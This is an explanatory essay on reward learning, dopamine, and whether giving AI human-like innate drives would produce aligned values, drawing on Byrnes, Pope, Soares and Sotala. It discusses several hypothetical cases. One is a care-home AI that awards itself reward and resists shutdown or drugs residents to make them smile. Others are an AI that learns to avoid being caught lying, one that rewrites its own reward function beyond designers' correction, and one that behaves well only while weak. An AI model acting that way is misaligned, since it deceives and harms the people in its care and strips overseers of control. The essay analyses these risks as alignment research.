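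How we should describe B-19 and his button depends on where we draw the boundary between the learner and its environment. If the learner is the whole man, then reward comes from things like meals and friendships, and the electrode only imitates it. If the learner is only the part of his brain that receives the signal, then the electrode is part of its environment, and a life of pressing the button could be full of real reward. Nothing about his brain settles which description to use, so anyone who asks whether a life contains a lot of reward has to choose a boundary first.

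### The dispute over dopamine

Most of these theories assume that the brain has a training signal roughly like the kind in Nina's table. The usual candidate is the dopamine prediction error, but its problems have led some neuroscientists to look for a replacement. The neuroscientist Mark Humphries told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that "it felt like the story was finished", but that it isn't.

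The best-known rival is ANCCR, which Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022. Temporal-difference learning works forward from the tone to the cheese, whereas in ANCCR the mouse gets the cheese and looks back for what came before it. If the tone preceded cheese more often than chance would explain, the mouse concludes that the tone may be a cause. In this theory, dopamine signals which events have causes worth learning, not how much better things went than expected.

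The evidence so far does not clearly favor either side. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* reports results in mice that conflict with ANCCR but fit temporal-difference learning, if the model suitably represents the waiting time between trials. Vijay Namboodiri, who helped propose ANCCR, says in The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that recent circuit experiments by Campbell and colleagues do not completely rule out ANCCR. Naoshige Uchida, who worked on those experiments, says that reward learning also depends on other mechanisms, some of which may not involve dopamine.

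Other researchers question whether dopamine's main role is in learning. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, used force sensors to detect very small movements in mice whose heads were held still. They argue that the dopamine activity usually attributed to learning instead reflects the animals' performance. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a study that supports the opposite conclusion, that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, think dopamine is involved in both learning and performance, which would fit its role in wanting.

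Once an animal fully expects a reward, its prediction error should stay near zero as the animal approaches it, but dopamine often climbs steadily. *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) describes a model that explains the climb by combining two kinds of learning. If that model is right, dopamine can still carry a prediction error, but the brain computes it in a more complicated way than the equation for the mouse suggests.

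Which theory of dopamine is right matters most for adding up the reward in a life such as Ruth's, because the sum requires a single quantity that a dinner, a cello lesson and a toothache all raise or lower. Dopamine may not supply that quantity if it carries several signals or mostly marks causes worth learning, and there is no comparable evidence that any other brain signal does. Other claims about alignment depend much less on the theory. Anna's refusal of the pill, for example, means the same whichever theory is right.

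## What the answer means for copying evolution's way of producing values

Nobody knows how to write human values as computer code, but children routinely acquire them. Some alignment researchers therefore propose copying that process by giving an AI innate drives, such as sympathy and curiosity, and letting it learn its values from experience.

Byrnes has worked on this idea for years. The future AI he has in mind would learn the way he thinks the brain does, mainly from reward and its own experience. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well. He would not copy every human drive, since an AI doesn't need bloodlust or teenage angst.

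### The objection from contraception

Natural selection favored genes that spread, yet it produced people who use contraception. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see this as a warning about AI. Soares points out that apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure, with no concept of genetic fitness. When their descendants became clever enough to understand fitness, they kept pursuing food and sex instead, and invented condoms. An AI might similarly behave as its designers intended while it is weak, then pursue something else once it is capable enough to get it by new means.

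The objection is compatible with people caring about having children. In *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares says only that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. A couple who have two children and could afford six care about something close to fitness, but they spend much of their time and money on other things. Soares argues that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

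In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that selection targets particular traits rather than fitness, which measures how strongly those traits are favored. Suppose 1% of a light peppered moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring. The light moth's fitness is then 0.01 × 300 = 3. In a sooty city, dark coloring might raise survival to 1.33% and fitness to about 4. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths would make up 88% of the population after seven generations. When the air clears, selection favors light moths again. AI developers, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects an AI to stick to its training goal more reliably than people stick to fitness.

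He also thinks contraception is a poor example. Long before modern contraception, people limited their families through infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Selection gave people desires to have sex, have children and look after them, along with many competing desires, and people still act on that mixture.

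One critic replied that the moths' colors were hardly arbitrary, because each color spread by helping moths survive and reproduce in the conditions of the time. On this view, selection favored reproduction throughout, even as the colors changed. The critic also argued that old drives can produce very different behavior in a new environment. Sotala is probably right that people have kept their ancestral desires, but that offers little reassurance to a designer who cares about results if the same desires lead to large families in one century and birth rates below replacement in another.

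Jacob Cannell goes further than Sotala and calls humans a success for evolution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, we should find traces of intelligent species that died out, such as dinosaurs or elephant-like animals that built cities.

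A pseudonymous critic, TekhneMakre, answered that selection favors genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to its total size. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a gene gives its carriers 10% more surviving children than their neighbors but reduces everyone's number of children by 30% once the whole population has it. The gene will spread to everyone, even though couples who used to raise two children now raise 2 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.54 and the species shrinks. A large population is therefore weak evidence that individuals want what selection favored.

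TekhneMakre and Cannell continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre noted that few men want to donate sperm, though it is an easy way to pass on their genes, and that the human population grew because of technology that people developed for reasons other than spreading their genes. Cannell replied that some men go to great lengths to donate, and that many individuals in any species fail to breed, so alignment with evolution can only be judged for the species as a whole. TekhneMakre eventually concluded that evolution has no goal for people to be misaligned with.

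The choice of standard even affects which organisms count as evolution's results. In *evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled pointed out that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do.

### Which part of the process a designer would copy

A designer copying this process can avoid most of that dispute, because human values arose in two steps. Selection shaped the reward circuitry and the learning machinery over millions of years. Each person's circuitry and experiences then produced that person's values. The designer takes evolution's place in the first step by choosing the reward function. The AI's training then corresponds to a person's life, so the designer needs to know how closely learned values track the reward function. The answer has to come from cases such as addiction, electrodes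 and fasting, since contraception is little help here.

Pope makes this argument in detail in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where he describes prehistoric and modern people as separate training runs. A woman who takes the pill grew up and learned her values in a world that already had it, rather than learning them on the savanna and then moving to a city. Her behavior therefore can't show what happens when a trained learner enters a new environment, as an AI does when a company releases it.

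Evolution also works in a way no sensible developer would imitate. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the genes, and death erases most of what the brain learned. Pope compares drawing lessons for AI from this process to worrying about all cars because one manufacturer used land mines as hubcaps.

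Pope adds that human lives provide far more evidence than human evolution, because billions of people have grown up with slightly different drives in different surroundings, whereas the species evolved once. He gave human learning about 66% of the weight and evolution about 4% in estimating how an AI's goals will relate to its training.

Pope considers it good news that people do not maximize their own reward. If learners reliably came to want reward, he argues, a powerful AI would probably wirehead. People instead came to care about things like dogs, friends and fairness. He expects such values to survive a great increase in power, since someone who loves dogs would not use that power to rid the world of them. He also thinks the process that forms human values is robust, because people who are blind from birth develop recognizably human values even though they miss every visual reward and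 much of their visual cortex is used for other functions.

The evidence from blindness is weaker than it seems because a blind child still has the drives for comfort, company and approval, which probably matter most for moral values. People who lack some of those social drives would be a better test. The dog lover is also a favorable case, because nothing in the example acts on their own reward circuitry. By contrast, Portenoy's patient loved her family until she gained control of an electrode. Pope accepts that many people would ruin themselves through reckless self-modification, but he thinks greater capability alone would not make their values alien.

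### Finding the right drives

Critics reply that Pope's comparison takes for granted the hardest part of the work. Evolution has already found the reward circuitry that every child is born with, but AI designers have to find a reward function themselves. That might require something like evolution, in which developers train many AIs with different drives and keep the ones that behave well in tests. The developers could then end up with AIs whose good behavior in the tests came from caring about something else, and the objection from contraception would apply after all.

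Pope answers that developers have other options, such as training a reward model on human judgments. This would avoid a blind search, but it would no longer copy the human drives, and the AI would learn the judges' mistakes along with their good sense.

Similar drives can also lead to very different values. Much the same innate circuitry produced both slaveholders and abolitionists. One critic compared human values to a bullet hole that a second shot from the same gun is unlikely to go through. Small differences grow because people change their surroundings and then learn from the changed surroundings.

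Turner worries less about such differences. He imagines a version of himself who grew up with an innate fondness for spiders instead of small fluffy animals, and he thinks the two could get along. One part of the galaxy could have bunnies and another could have spiders. That arrangement requires both Turners to have some power, or at least to respect each other's wishes, because if the spider lover controlled everything, the bunnies would depend on his goodwill.

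An AI's sympathy might also attach to the wrong creatures. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes mentions that an AI could feel compassion for other AIs but be indifferent to people. Even humans don't reliably care about weaker beings, as their treatment of farm animals shows. Defenders of the proposal reply that some people do care deeply about animals, and that designers could learn from the best examples instead of the average. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so designers who deliberately aimed for kindness might get well beyond the human range. But the kindest person in a thousand was judged kind while holding ordinary human power, and might behave differently with far more.

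### What each finding would imply

Suppose engineers build an AI to run a care home, and its reward function gives it one point for every smile on a resident's face. The engineers want the residents to be happy, and smiles are the best sign of happiness that the AI's cameras can detect. The AI might come to want any of the following.

| What the AI wants | What it might do | How predictable it is |
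|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Award itself points and stop anyone from switching it off | High, because any learner of this kind would seek more points |
| The signal's usual causes | Make residents smile, by singing with them or by drugging them | Fairly high, if the engineers know which causes it learned to want |
| Something that has drifted from both | Keep the morning singalong going after the residents are sick of it | Low, because it depends on what the AI happened to learn |

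Copying the human process would be dangerous if people who grow up under a reward system usually end up like Boris, who comes to dinner for the feeling. Boris is harmless at a dinner party because he needs the host to get that feeling. The AI could control its own reward, and would then have no further use for the residents.

If people usually end up like Anna, who wants the food and her friends, the prospects are better. An AI like Anna would want something in the care home and would refuse the free points. But smiles and happiness occur together throughout its training, so it could come to want the smiles instead, even if its designers had thought only about happiness.

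Values that drift could be better or worse than the designers hoped. Clara keeps her promise although the dinner brings her little reward, and most people would want an AI to be as reliable. But the process that produced Clara could also produce someone just as firmly attached to a cruel tradition.

### Why close tracking is not simply good

Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) why a designer might not want an AI's learned values to track its reward function as closely as possible. As the AI's desires come to fit the function more closely, they also fit the function's errors more closely.

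Suppose singing produces 8 smiles an hour in the care home and a certain drug produces 20. Once the AI has tried the drug, further learning will raise the value it assigns to the drug toward 20, and it will come to prefer the drug to singing. The engineers could have predicted this by asking what produces the most smiles. But to prevent it, they would have to think of every such error and correct it before the AI found it.

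They could instead stop the AI's desires from changing after a year of singing, before it tries the drug, while letting it go on learning facts. Byrnes thinks a complete stop is too crude, though a more selective one might help. Either way, the AI's values would depend on what it happened to learn first. He considers this a minor problem compared with the AI applying its old concepts to new situations.

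For example, the AI may have learned to want the residents to flourish before someone invents a way to merge two people's memories. A person wondering whether the merged pair would flourish can imagine their life from several angles and notice how it feels. These feelings draw on innate human reactions. An AI without such reactions would have only its past examples to go on, and might extend them in ways people find absurd or horrible.

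A reader objected that current AI models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, using what they learned from human writing and later training. The reader also thought that morality owes more to culture than Byrnes allows, since for most of history people saw slaves suffer and did not object. Byrnes's essay partly answers the first point: the internet is full of science fiction, so many strange cases are not new to a model. The history of slavery supports the reader's claim that culture can extend compassion, but also shows that culture can suppress it for thousands of years.

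An AI might also act on its own to protect its desires from change. People do this when they refuse to try an addictive drug. Some go further and change their own reward function to match what they value. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. If an AI changed its reward function in this way, its designers would have good reason to be alarmed, because they would lose their main way of correcting it.

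### Designing a reward function

Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that researchers have neglected the choice of reward function. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, spends a few paragraphs on this choice and the rest on how to maximize reward. Yet a tiny change to the function can have an enormous effect. For example, if programmers swap the signs in a program that gets plus one for winning at Othello, it becomes very good at losing instead of winning.

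Training an AI to be honest shows why the choice is difficult. A reward function based only on outward behavior can penalize only the lies that someone detects, so punishing the AI for lying amounts to punishing it for getting caught. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught.

He thinks people's innate drives don't work this way, because they respond to thoughts as well as behavior. He imagines a supernatural being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. Nobody would find out, and the aliens are too far away to affect anyone on Earth. He would still refuse, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant.

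In 2025 he thought this worked partly because the brain stops updating its social reactions when no other people are present. Someone who cheats an absent friend and gets away with it therefore doesn't learn to feel good about it. In the *Notes*, from 2026, he says he had overestimated the importance of this pause. The pause alone would produce things like phobias. Kindness requires the reward function to respond to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

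Another reader suggested searching for good reward functions by computer simulation. Byrnes replied that researchers first need a theory that identifies a range of functions containing some good ones. Trial and error could then help set the strength of each drive, which he wouldn't know how to calculate. So he accepts some of the search that Pope's critics predict, along with its main danger, that the AI will face situations outside the laboratory that the tests did not include.

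### What human-like social drives leave unsolved

Byrnes would build an AI's social motivation mainly from two drives, one that makes other people's happiness rewarding and one that makes their approval rewarding. The first drive alone might produce an AI that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin. Byrnes hopes the second would prevent this by leading the AI to take pride in honesty and in respecting what people want. He doesn't know how strong to make the first drive, which would overwhelm that pride if it were too strong and have no effect if it were too weak.

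He also worried that people are honest only because they fear getting caught, a fear that a vastly more capable AI might never need to have. He noticed that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet readily disagrees with people who will think less of him for it. He concluded that he mostly cares about being an honest person, and that such a motive can survive extreme differences in power if it develops in the right way. His evidence is largely introspection, and he has never held such power himself.

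An AI that wanted one person's approval would probably learn to seem honest, because that earns approval. Byrnes would rather start by giving an AI an innate dislike of confusion. That AI might come to admire clear thinkers and then take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He would have it study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people its conclusions, even if they didn't want to hear them. He says he expects this plan to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse.

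The plan also requires a choice between continuing to update an AI's desires and stopping. Byrnes leans toward continuing, as happens in human life, and would rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it considers important. That works only if the AI already has good values when it begins to protect them.

There is also no detailed model of human emotions to build from, and Byrnes is still unsure how enjoying something turns into pride in it. He next wants to study why people's personalities differ. He thinks much of the variation comes from people having the same innate drives at different strengths, and a designer would need to know which strengths tend to produce an honest adult and which a manipulative one.
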